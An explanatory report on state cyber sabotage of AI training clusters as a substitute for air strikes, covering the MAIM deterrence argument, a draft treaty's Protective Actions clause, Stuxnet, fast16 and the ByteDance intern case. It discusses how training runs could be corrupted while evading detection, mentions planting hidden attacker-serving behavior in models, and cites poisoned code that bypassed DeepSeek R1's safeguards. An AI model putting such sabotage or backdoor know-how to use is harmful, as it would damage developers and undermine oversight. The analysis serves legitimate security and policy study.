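# Cyber Sabotage of AI Infrastructure as an Alternative to Air Strikes

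## What it means to disable an AI project by cyber means

Cyber sabotage of AI infrastructure is the use of computer access to disable, damage or degrade the equipment, software or data that an AI project depends on. It differs from cyber espionage, in which the intruder wants only information. As a proposal for state policy, it dates mostly from 2025, when one group of strategists argued that great powers would sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects and another group drafted a treaty clause that would permit such sabotage. Both groups also contemplated military strikes on data centers and cited Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

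These proposals stem from a fear of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. A state that built such a system might dominate all others if it kept control of it, or endanger everybody, itself included, if it lost control. A government that fears either outcome has a reason to stop a rival's project before it finishes. Cyber sabotage is appealing because it is quieter than bombing the rival's data centers, which could start a war with a state that may well have nuclear weapons.

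### What a training cluster depends on

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. A computer feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in the model's answers, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. The largest training runs last weeks or months and produce a set of files holding the final weights.

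Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Those chips, together with their power, cooling and network, make up a training cluster. Each chip handles a share of the calculation and has to exchange results with others during training, so a slow network or a few stalled machines can hold up the rest. The chips also turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and without cooling they soon slow down or shut off. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accordingly defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips.

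A frontier project's size makes it fairly easy to notice and gives a saboteur many targets. But Barnett and Scher warn that if a dangerous capability came from a small amount of extra training on an existing model, rivals might get no early warning and find little to attack.

Developers guard against ordinary breakdowns by saving checkpoints, copies of the model partway through training from which the run can restart. Checkpoints also limit what an attacker gains by interrupting a run, because engineers can reload the last intact copy and lose only the work done since. To set a project back further, an attacker would have to keep the cluster out of service, destroy the saved copies, or corrupt the run so gradually that the checkpoints contain the corruption too.

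Computer security specialists classify such harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Stealing the weights breaches confidentiality, tampering with training data attacks integrity, and shutting down the cooling attacks availability. Sabotage covers the last two. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that companies already protect availability well, because outages cost them revenue, but neglect integrity. They also distinguish "model sabotage", which makes a model less capable, from "model subversion", which plants hidden behavior that serves the attacker. A subverter wants the model to be finished and used, so subversion is a poor fit for a state that wants to stop the project.

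### The escalation ladder of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument for sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They claim that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and that this expectation will deter the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers and needs no treaty.

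They set out the means of disabling a project as a ladder, from the least to the most violent.

| Step | Actions that Hendrycks and colleagues name |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications, personal devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Tampering by insiders with weights, training data or chip factories; quiet degradation of training by hackers; raised failure rates in chips; theft of weights |
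| Overt cyberattack | Visible disruption of a data center, its cooling or nearby power plants; deletion of code |
| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centers or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers at once; threats against assets unrelated to AI |

The comparison with Stuxnet applies to the second step. Hackers would degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly, much as Stuxnet's makers tried to damage Iran's enrichment program without revealing themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are "likely unnecessary", and they recommend that states develop the ability to mount cyberattacks on AI projects so that they don't have to bomb them.

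Hendrycks and colleagues expect some cyberattacks to disrupt an AI project severely while leaving few overt signs and causing "minimal diplomatic fallout". They argue that such attacks can stay secret because the results of AI training are hard to predict. Two runs with the same design can end differently, and developers cannot predict very well how good a model will be even when nothing has gone wrong. A disappointing result therefore has many plausible explanations other than sabotage.

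They offer no measurements in support, and Banerjee and Aarne give some reason for doubt. Developers routinely record the model's error at each checkpoint, so direct tampering with the weights shows up as a sudden jump, and standard tests easily reveal lost capability. Poisoned training data is harder to trace, and so presumably are small faults slipped into the training software, a method that Banerjee and Aarne leave aside but consider quite plausible in an intense arms race between the United States and China. Developers may also notice that a model has got worse without knowing that somebody made it worse. On balance, slow, slight damage seems easy to hide, but anything abrupt enough to halt a run seems hard to hide. This is a problem for an attacker who needs the project to fail, since slight damage may leave the rival with a model that is still dangerous.

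In a table of policy problems, Hendrycks and colleagues classify preparing cyberattacks on data centers as "tame", meaning that it has clear boundaries and a clear test of success. They classify defining escalation thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no final solution. The "tame" label looks optimistic. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would be possible at all, since each attack may use up a method and prompt the victim to improve its defenses.

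Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a data center underground to protect it could make it take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that insiders and hackers could still compromise it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the opposite possibility, that projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM can therefore be tolerably peaceful only if the cyber steps of the escalation ladder work.

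### Protective Actions in a draft agreement

A second proposal would put sabotage into a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The coalition would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, monitor smaller ones, gather large clusters into inspected facilities and restrict research. Article XII, "Protective Actions", deals with states that cheat and states that never joined.

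Any party could invoke it on credible evidence that a state or other actor was developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or imminently intended to. Paragraph 3 then gives examples of what the party might do:

- cyber operations to sabotage AI development
- interdiction or seizure of large chip clusters
- military action to disable or destroy AI hardware
- physical disablement of facilities or assets that directly enable the development

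The text names cyber sabotage and lists it first, but the order carries no legal weight. Scher and colleagues make all Protective Actions a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, though they waive this sequence in emergencies. Their commentary adds that airstrikes should wait until all other diplomacy has failed. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also groups cyber and military operations together as measures for extreme cases. Article XII does not require a state to try hacking before bombing. However, the requirements that an action be necessary and proportionate, and that the acting state minimize harm to civilians where practical, would favor trying hacking first wherever it had a fair chance of success.

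Under the draft, the acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and what would end the operation, either at the outset or "as soon as security permits". This condition is hard to reconcile with the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which depends on the victim blaming bad luck. A state could perhaps delay its statement while the damage accumulated, but the draft is plainly written for sabotage that the state eventually acknowledges.

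An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review each action afterwards. It would decide by consensus, so a member could apparently block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* lists the same actions but gives the review to a fifteen-seat council that votes by majority. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". No government has adopted either text, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

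The commentary cites as precedents UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. It does not compare what Stuxnet achieved with what the bombings achieved.

### Force and self-defense under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter has two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force under Chapter VII, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". On the usual reading, an armed attack is more serious than a use of force, so a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force.

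Scher and colleagues base Article XII on Article 51. Because a superintelligence could do enormous harm very quickly, they reason, self-defense may require action before one exists. This is a very broad reading of self-defense, since a training run is not itself an attack. They also have the parties agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or as a justification for force. That promise might restrain governments that had signed, but it could not bind those that had not, which Article XII also covers. Whether disabling a cluster by computer amounts to force is a separate question. Lawyers often start with the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations.

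### Stopping a project and coercing a government

A state may sabotage a project to stop it outright, or use the threat of sabotage to coerce another government into changing its decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues want to do both. Quietly degrading a training run is an attempt to stop it. They also argue that the threat of an attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, which is coercion.

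For the first purpose, the attacker needs the project to fail, but the victim need not know who was responsible, or even that it was attacked. The attacker has to detect the project and act within what Barnett and Scher call the breakout time, which is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Even then, the attack usually only delays the project, because the victim keeps its engineers and its knowledge, and probably most of its chips.

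Barnett and Scher list further requirements for coercion: clear red lines that each side can monitor, a credible ability to carry out the threat, the will to do so, a penalty large enough to matter, and an opposing government that weighs gains and losses as expected. They add that projects' computer security must be strong enough to keep out thieves and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them.

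Secrecy helps with the first purpose but hinders the second, because a government that attributes a failed run to bad luck has no reason to change its policy. It is disputed whether a deniable attack can ever support a credible threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites critics including David Abecassis, who also helped write the draft agreement.

### The public record so far

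As of December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a state sabotaging a frontier training run. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because a successful covert operation might never become public.

Several reported events come close to disabling an AI project by cyber means. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of copying the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), but such copying leaves the original model working. OpenAI halted some training in August 2026 after an autonomous cyberattack, ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), but the company made that decision itself, on safety grounds. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case of poisoned training data, in which a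 lone security researcher planted text in public code repositories that let users bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

The other evidence consists of warnings. The OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025) records one about American facilities, including those under construction. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls the targeting of data centers that serve military AI "plausible". For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked industry and government experts to rank priorities, and the experts put a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance. Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless judge state sabotage of AI models unlikely at current capability levels. They point out that states have historically saved such operations for weapons programs and critical infrastructure, and they expect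 AI to become a target too as it grows more important to both.

The case for cyber sabotage as a substitute for air strikes rests on analogy. Case reports describe state attacks on centrifuges and power grids, which are very different from AI infrastructure. Engineers' measurements of ordinary faults give some idea of how easily a training run goes wrong, but nobody was attacking those runs. Legal texts and government statements address the lawfulness of sabotage, while the work on its credibility is strategic theory, much of it from the study of nuclear weapons. The only systematic evidence on how governments and publics respond to cyberattacks comes from incident datasets, war games and surveys, which deal almost entirely with targets other than AI.

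## What Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges

In the mid-2000s Israel was pressing for a military strike on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which the United States feared was a step towards a nuclear weapon. President George W. Bush reportedly disliked both supporting an Israeli strike and relying on negotiation, so he asked his staff for a third option. The military proposed a cyber operation. This account, which *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) retells, comes mostly from journalists who interviewed American officials. If this account is right, Stuxnet, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, was intended from the start as a substitute for bombing.

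Security researchers have analyzed Stuxnet's code and know in detail what it could do, and international inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months. But nobody has published how many of the plant's control computers the malware reached, so its role in the centrifuge failures is still an inference.

### How the malware worked

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall, thin rotor, which separates the lighter uranium that reactors and bombs need from the heavier kind. Iran used the IR-1, an obsolete European design, and connected the machines in groups of 164 called cascades. The rotors turned about 63,000 times a minute in a near vacuum, and they often broke. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency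 (IAEA) who put normal losses at up to ten percent a year. Iran could make centrifuges faster than they failed, and it built a protection system whose valves cut off a failing machine so the rest of the cascade could keep running.

The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the malware in. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) argues that the attackers infected contractors, who had legitimate access to the plant but much weaker security, and who unwittingly brought the malware in on laptops or USB sticks. Later versions could also copy themselves between computers, and they eventually spread far beyond Iran. Inside the plant, the malware searched for particular industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves and motors. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) concludes that it was ultimately designed to reprogram these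 controllers and hide the changes from the operators.

Stuxnet contained two separate attacks on the rotors. The earlier one closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave, and the rising pressure put more strain on the rotors. Meanwhile, the control room's screens repeated 21 seconds of normal readings that the malware had recorded. If the attackers had let the pressure climb far enough, the gas would have solidified and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but they took care to stop well short of that. Langner infers that they wanted rotors to wear out early, at scattered times, because a mass failure would have led Iranian engineers to the cause fairly quickly.

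The second attack, introduced in 2009, changed the rotors' speed. It set them to spin at up to 84,600 revolutions a minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it set them to slow almost to a stop and speed up again over fifty minutes, which would take them through speeds at which they vibrate dangerously. Albright and colleagues calculate that the higher speed is close to the most the aluminum rotor could withstand. But they point out that fifteen minutes may have been too short for the rotors to reach it, and that the slowdown may have reduced their speed by less than a fifth before the time ran out. The code is therefore not enough to determine how many rotors would have broken in each cycle.

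Popular accounts often say, as Aanonsen still does, that Stuxnet played back recorded readings during the speed attack. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The speed attack used a much cruder disguise. The malware suspended the normal control program, so any screen that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last ones. Langner thinks that experienced engineers would eventually have found this with ordinary diagnostic tools, and that staff could have heard the rotors slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

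*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates the start of development to as early as November 2005 and the first known release to November 2007. The largest known loss of centrifuges came in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly four years after development began. Nobody knows whether the pressure attack had broken anything before then.

### How many centrifuges broke

The IAEA's quarterly reports show trouble in one part of the plant, a module called A26 that held 18 cascades, or 2,952 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues extracted these figures:

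| Period | Cascades enriching | Cascades not enriching |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 12, of which Iran had disconnected 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades contained 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines, presumably because they had broken, and most later accounts repeat this number. That is about 12 percent of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz by November 2009, the peak for that period. At an ordinary breakage rate of ten percent a year, the whole plant could have lost nearly as many in twelve months. But it was unusual for so many to fail within a few months, apparently most of them in a single module.

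There is good evidence that Stuxnet's makers were targeting these machines. The normal operating frequency in the code is 1,064 cycles a second, the same figure a government official gave for the IR-1 in a 2008 interview with Albright's Institute for Science and International Security. The evidence that the malware caused the losses in A26 is weaker. The speed attack began only if the malware found enough power supplies of two makes, one Finnish and one Iranian, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either. Iran bought such equipment from several countries, so parts of the plant may have been immune by accident. That might explain why the neighboring module, A24, kept running almost normally, although Iran may also have replaced broken machines there too quickly for inspectors to notice.

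Badly made parts could also have caused the losses. But A26 had been running fairly well until the middle of 2009, and a manufacturing fault doesn't easily explain why its centrifuges failed so late. Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that the attackers had damaged "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Stuxnet is probably the best explanation for the failures in A26, but the figure of 1,000 is an estimate of how many centrifuges Iran replaced, and some of those might have failed anyway.

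### How much time Iran lost

Iran's output of low-enriched uranium, which it could have enriched further for a bomb, rose while these centrifuges were breaking. Albright and colleagues found that the rate of production increased significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and then held steady for months. According to the Cato Institute, the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. The stockpile is a poor measure of the damage, though, because it grows as long as the plant runs at all. Other signs point to some harm. In the months after February 2010, Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of product, and its output stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. Six cascades in A26 were still idle in August 2010.

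In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped all enrichment and gave no reason, which led Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) to ask in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible. By February 2011 their institute had drafted an assessment, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), which concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not "even delay the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium".

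Estimates of the total delay Stuxnet caused differ widely. Langner estimated two years, and other estimates from the period range from one to two years. Rebecca Slayton, a specialist in technology and security, estimates fewer than three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and concludes that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was not very effective, came at the wrong time, and may even have left Iran better off.

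Barzashka also relied on IAEA data. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she argued that Iran had more centrifuges after Stuxnet was discovered than before, and that the attack exposed weaknesses Iran could then repair. Stuxnet may still have slowed Iran, which might have expanded faster without it. But claims of a delay of a year or more also depend on a guess about how fast Iran would otherwise have expanded, which is hard to estimate because Iran had never run the IR-1 reliably.

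Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The plant's growth can suggest a delay in 2010, but its uranium output shows hardly any. Langner accepts that Stuxnet did not significantly reduce production of low-enriched uranium, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate of a two-year delay. The inspectors' figures seem to support a delay of some months at most.

Stuxnet may also have reduced Iranian confidence. One participant told *The New York Times* that the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid", and Iran fired some of its nuclear scientists. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this kind of sabotage. In the model, a government under sanctions decides whether to continue a project by weighing its cost against its chance of success, which the government judges partly by how well the work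 is going. A hidden attack makes the work go badly, so the government concludes that its own engineers are not capable enough and may abandon a project that would have succeeded.

Vićić and colleagues suggest that this helped to bring Iran into the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. They admit that nobody can know whether the talks would have started without Stuxnet, and their evidence is mostly timing. Their other result, which is more relevant to AI, is that the effect fades as the target comes to expect sabotage, because it then discounts its failures and carries on. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing but has to keep attacking to stop the target from growing even more confident. Iran suspected sabotage almost immediately after later accidents at Natanz. This is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, who count on a rival blaming bad luck but also want every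 great power to expect such attacks.

### What the attack required

Langner thinks the attackers must have tested Stuxnet on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty machines respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. Only a state could have built such a test cascade. The attackers also needed to know how Iran had arranged its valves, sensors and power supplies, including details that IAEA inspectors did not know. The pressure attack fitted one arrangement so closely that a modest change to the plant would have defeated it. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each cascade.

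Slayton identifies intelligence as the largest expense. Engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant without writing it down, so attackers cannot steal it from a computer and need spies on site. Langner, in an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), estimates that concealment took up well over half of the development budget.

Slayton concludes from costs like these that Stuxnet was probably much more expensive for the attackers than for Iran. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, had reached a similar view in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He argued that only powerful states could carry out such a complex operation, and that it gave them only a marginal advantage. He therefore saw Stuxnet as evidence against the idea that cyberweapons let the weak threaten the strong, which many people had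 taken it to prove.

Comparing the two sides' spending does not settle whether the attack was worthwhile. Reviewing Slayton's article for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Brandon Valeriano suggests that the payoff matters more. Slayton says that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program far above anything they spent on attacking or defending it, and warns that a determined attacker may be willing to pay. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence might destroy it would hardly be deterred by a cost like Stuxnet's, though the four years of preparation would be a bigger problem.

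### Natanz and a training cluster

The two targets are most alike in that software controls expensive equipment in both, but centrifuges break much more easily than AI chips. An IR-1 rotor ran near the limit of what its metal could bear, so an instruction to spin faster was enough to damage it. An AI chip has no moving parts and protects itself from overheating. A saboteur would probably find it easier to stop a cluster or corrupt its calculations than to destroy it. The difference also matters in law, because physical damage led most of the lawyers Foltz consulted for *Stuxnet, "Schmitt Analysis," and the Cyber "Use of Force" Debate* (2012) to regard Stuxnet as a use of force.

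Iran's centrifuges, like chips, were replaceable. Iran designed Natanz so that its staff could swap broken centrifuges quickly, and Langner counts about 4,000 in operation in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 ready for use. The two figures add up to roughly the number installed at the plant, so many of the spares may have been standing idle in their cascades. Langner concludes that even if the attackers had destroyed every working centrifuge at once, Iran would have lost no more than two years. He compares this with a 1981 earthquake that destroyed 4,000 Pakistani centrifuges but didn't prevent Pakistan from getting the bomb.

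Spare machines would protect an AI developer in the same way. Suppose an attack permanently disabled 12 percent of a cluster's chips, the same share of centrifuges that Iran is thought to have lost. If the other chips kept working and could split the work evenly, a three-month training run would take less than two weeks longer. A large developer also keeps adding chips, and might replace the broken ones before the run ended. Replacement would be harder for a developer that export controls had cut off from the best chips, much as sanctions forced Iran to smuggle in control equipment.

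A saboteur would also have less time to disrupt an AI training run than Stuxnet had to disrupt enrichment. The speed attack struck about once every 27 days, which suited a program that Iran expected to run for many years. A three-month training run would leave room for three or four such attacks. The attackers would also need their access and method ready before the run began, and they might have to prepare both again for the next cluster. Uranium that Iran had already enriched stayed enriched when the centrifuges broke, and a developer can likewise go back to a checkpoint. Gradual corruption of a training run, however, can also spoil its checkpoints.

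A large AI company is far more open than Natanz was. It has remote staff, outside suppliers, and constantly updated software, so an attacker should find it easier to get in. Practicing the attack might also be easier. Langner observes that most modern plants use standard control equipment from a handful of vendors, and the same is probably true of the power and cooling systems in data centers. A state with its own AI industry could test an attack on similar chips and would need nothing as exotic as a uranium cascade. It would still have to learn how the rival's engineers had built their own training software.

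An attack on an AI developer, on the other hand, may be harder to hide. At Natanz, the operators got their information from the same controllers that the malware had taken over. An AI developer has several separate checks, from its error logs to repeating a suspicious calculation on other machines, and employs many people who are good at finding faults in software. Langner says that a specialist who had examined the data traffic between Natanz's computers and controllers would have realized within hours that something was wrong, but apparently nobody in Iran examined it.

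### The limits of a single case

Stuxnet proves that a state can damage machinery inside a guarded plant with no internet connection, and that the malware can go publicly unidentified for more than two years after its release. We can't infer from it how often such operations succeed. The public knows about Stuxnet because it was discovered, and Vićić and colleagues expect that most operations of this kind never are. Some of the hidden ones may have worked better, and others may have failed without the target noticing.

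Whether Stuxnet succeeded depends on what its makers wanted. Albright and colleagues say that it failed if the aim was to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but may have succeeded for a while if the aim was to break a limited number and slow Iran down without being caught. This offers some encouragement to a saboteur who only needs to delay a rival's AI project, but not to one who needs to stop a particular model from ever being finished, because Natanz went on producing enriched uranium throughout.

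Aanonsen argues that much of the belief that cyber operations can replace military force grew out of Stuxnet, so Stuxnet is not independent support for it. Aanonsen also argues that public knowledge of the operation rests on opaque sources and selective disclosures. Some of the officials who described it to reporters took part in it and, as Langner remarks, seemed eager to take the credit. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz, so if Stuxnet did replace an air strike, it did so only for a time.

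## Evidence on corrupted computations and disturbed training runs

Stuxnet broke machines, but software can't easily break AI chips, so a saboteur would more likely try to corrupt their calculations. At least one apparently state-made piece of malware, known as fast16, was built to corrupt calculations. It dates from about 2005 and was unexplained until the security firm SentinelOne described it in April 2026. In a much smaller case in 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern of disrupting his colleagues' model training. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of the time lost in either case. But engineers have published figures on how often large training runs fail by accident and how well they recover, which can be used to estimate roughly how much time different kinds of attack would waste.

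### Fast16 and simulated explosions

Fast16 altered the results of engineering software that simulates physical events such as crashes and explosions. SentinelOne named three programs as possible targets but could not tell what the attackers wanted to spoil (The Hacker News, 2026). One was LS-DYNA, an American program that Iranian researchers had probably used in work related to nuclear weapons. The others were a Chinese package for designing buildings and a platform for modeling water flow. An independent analysis from the same month, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, found that the malware changed results only after some simulated quantity reached a certain level. Its author could not identify the quantity and doubted that anyone would ever learn what the victims had been simulating.

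Within weeks, *Fast16* by Symantec, another security firm, found that the quantity was density. The malware acted only during full simulations of a high-explosive detonation, in LS-DYNA or the similar program AUTODYN, and only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19. According to Symantec, it reaches 30 only in an implosion device, a bomb in which explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction starts. A car-crash simulation on an infected computer would have given correct results.

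Past that threshold, fast16 reported pressures that were too low. The likely purpose, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, was to convince engineers that their design had failed, so that they would keep changing a design that might have worked. David Albright, whose institute also studied the broken centrifuges at Natanz, told Zero Day that such tampering would have wasted the program's time and money and discouraged its staff. He doubts that the false figures were ever used in real equipment. Symantec is less sure what the engineers would have concluded. It thinks the figures might have suggested failure, success or just an anomaly, but that any of these would probably have delayed a bomb.

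It is also unclear how well the tampering was hidden. Albright thinks engineers would have seen nothing odd in a reduction of 1 to 5 percent, but Symantec's description implies larger changes in some runs. In one version of the attack, the reported pressure was accurate at the threshold density, then fell steadily as a share of the true value, reaching 1 percent at twice that density. At 33 grams per cubic centimeter, it would already have been about a tenth too low. Symantec says an expert might have noticed that the altered figures no longer agreed with related ones.

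The victims may have noticed that something was wrong. Fast16 contained separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the software and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then added support for it. If so, the attackers had ongoing intelligence on which version the engineers were using, which is a much larger commitment than writing the malware once.

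Fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a suspect calculation on one of them would have got the same wrong result. In *Fast16*, Paganini (2026) quotes SentinelOne's researchers, who point out that a check on a separate system would have defeated the sabotage. An AI developer could run such checks on short stretches of training, but could hardly afford to repeat a whole frontier run. Nobody knows in advance what weights a training run should produce either, whereas physics determines the right answer to a simulation. On the other hand, Symantec's Vikram Thakur told Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers, and AI developers today have much more reason to be suspicious.

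The evidence on fast16's origin is circumstantial but fairly strong. Its name appears in a file that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017, along with hacking tools apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin", while Zero Day thinks the United States, Israel or another ally made it. Albright believes the target was Iran, though he cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, from the Chinese security company Antiy, praises SentinelOne's technical work but argues that the timing of its publication served an American campaign to intimidate opponents in the Middle East. Antiy and Zero Day reject SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, because Stuxnet was already in development in 2005.

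There is no public evidence of how much fast16 delayed its victims' work, or of which computers it infected. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons program in 2003. Albright believes that work resumed on a much smaller scale, mainly as computer simulation, which would have made the simulations an attractive target. But it would also mean that fast16 was slowing a project already making little progress. A copy of the malware sat in a public database of suspicious files from 2016 or 2017 (accounts differ). A SentinelOne researcher noticed it in 2019 and spent years failing to decipher it before he and a colleague turned to AI for help. Fast16 is therefore good evidence that corrupted calculations can remain secret for a very long time, but it provides almost no evidence of their effects.

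### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in ByteDance's training systems. Some put the damage at up to $10 million (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with model training, but it called the claims of huge losses and of 8,000 affected AI chips "seriously exaggerated". It said its large models, commercial projects and online business had not been harmed.

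ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million (Mo and Goh, 2024). Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, describe a memo in which the company alleged that Tian was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company accused him of tampering with code in June and July 2024 and significantly disrupting model training for one research project. Legal experts thought the sum matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power (TechNode, 2024). Tian denied any involvement at the time.

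The court awarded much less than ByteDance had asked for, ordering Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Bloomberg. ByteDance appealed, as ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported, and the appeal was undecided in mid-October 2026. The award settles for now what Tian owes under his contract, but it is a poor guide to how much training time the team lost.

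Tian said in a podcast in October 2026 that he had stopped a fellow intern's programs about five times over some ten days because that intern had been stopping other people's. He denied poisoning any models. ifeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) summarizes a report that former colleagues wrote in reply. They say that the faults began in March 2024, affected two projects and continued until July 30. By their account, the first project recovered when its lead researcher replaced a corrupted file with a clean copy. On the second, a video generator called Goku, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause. ifeng cautions that these are one side's allegations, and they describe a longer period than the company's memo did.

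If the former colleagues are right, one intern disrupted the work of skilled engineers for more than four months before they caught him, though by Tian's account the whole affair lasted ten days. He was an insider with legitimate access, and a foreign government would have to recruit such a person or get similar access some other way. The first project used fewer than a hundred AI chips, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), another Chinese report that relies mainly on the colleagues' account. A company probably watches a small research project much less closely than its most expensive training run, so we can't infer from this case whether the same conduct would go unnoticed for months on a frontier model.

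### How often training stops without an attacker

Large training runs are often interrupted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over a 54-day period of training at Meta, on a cluster of up to 16,384 AI chips. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78 percent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

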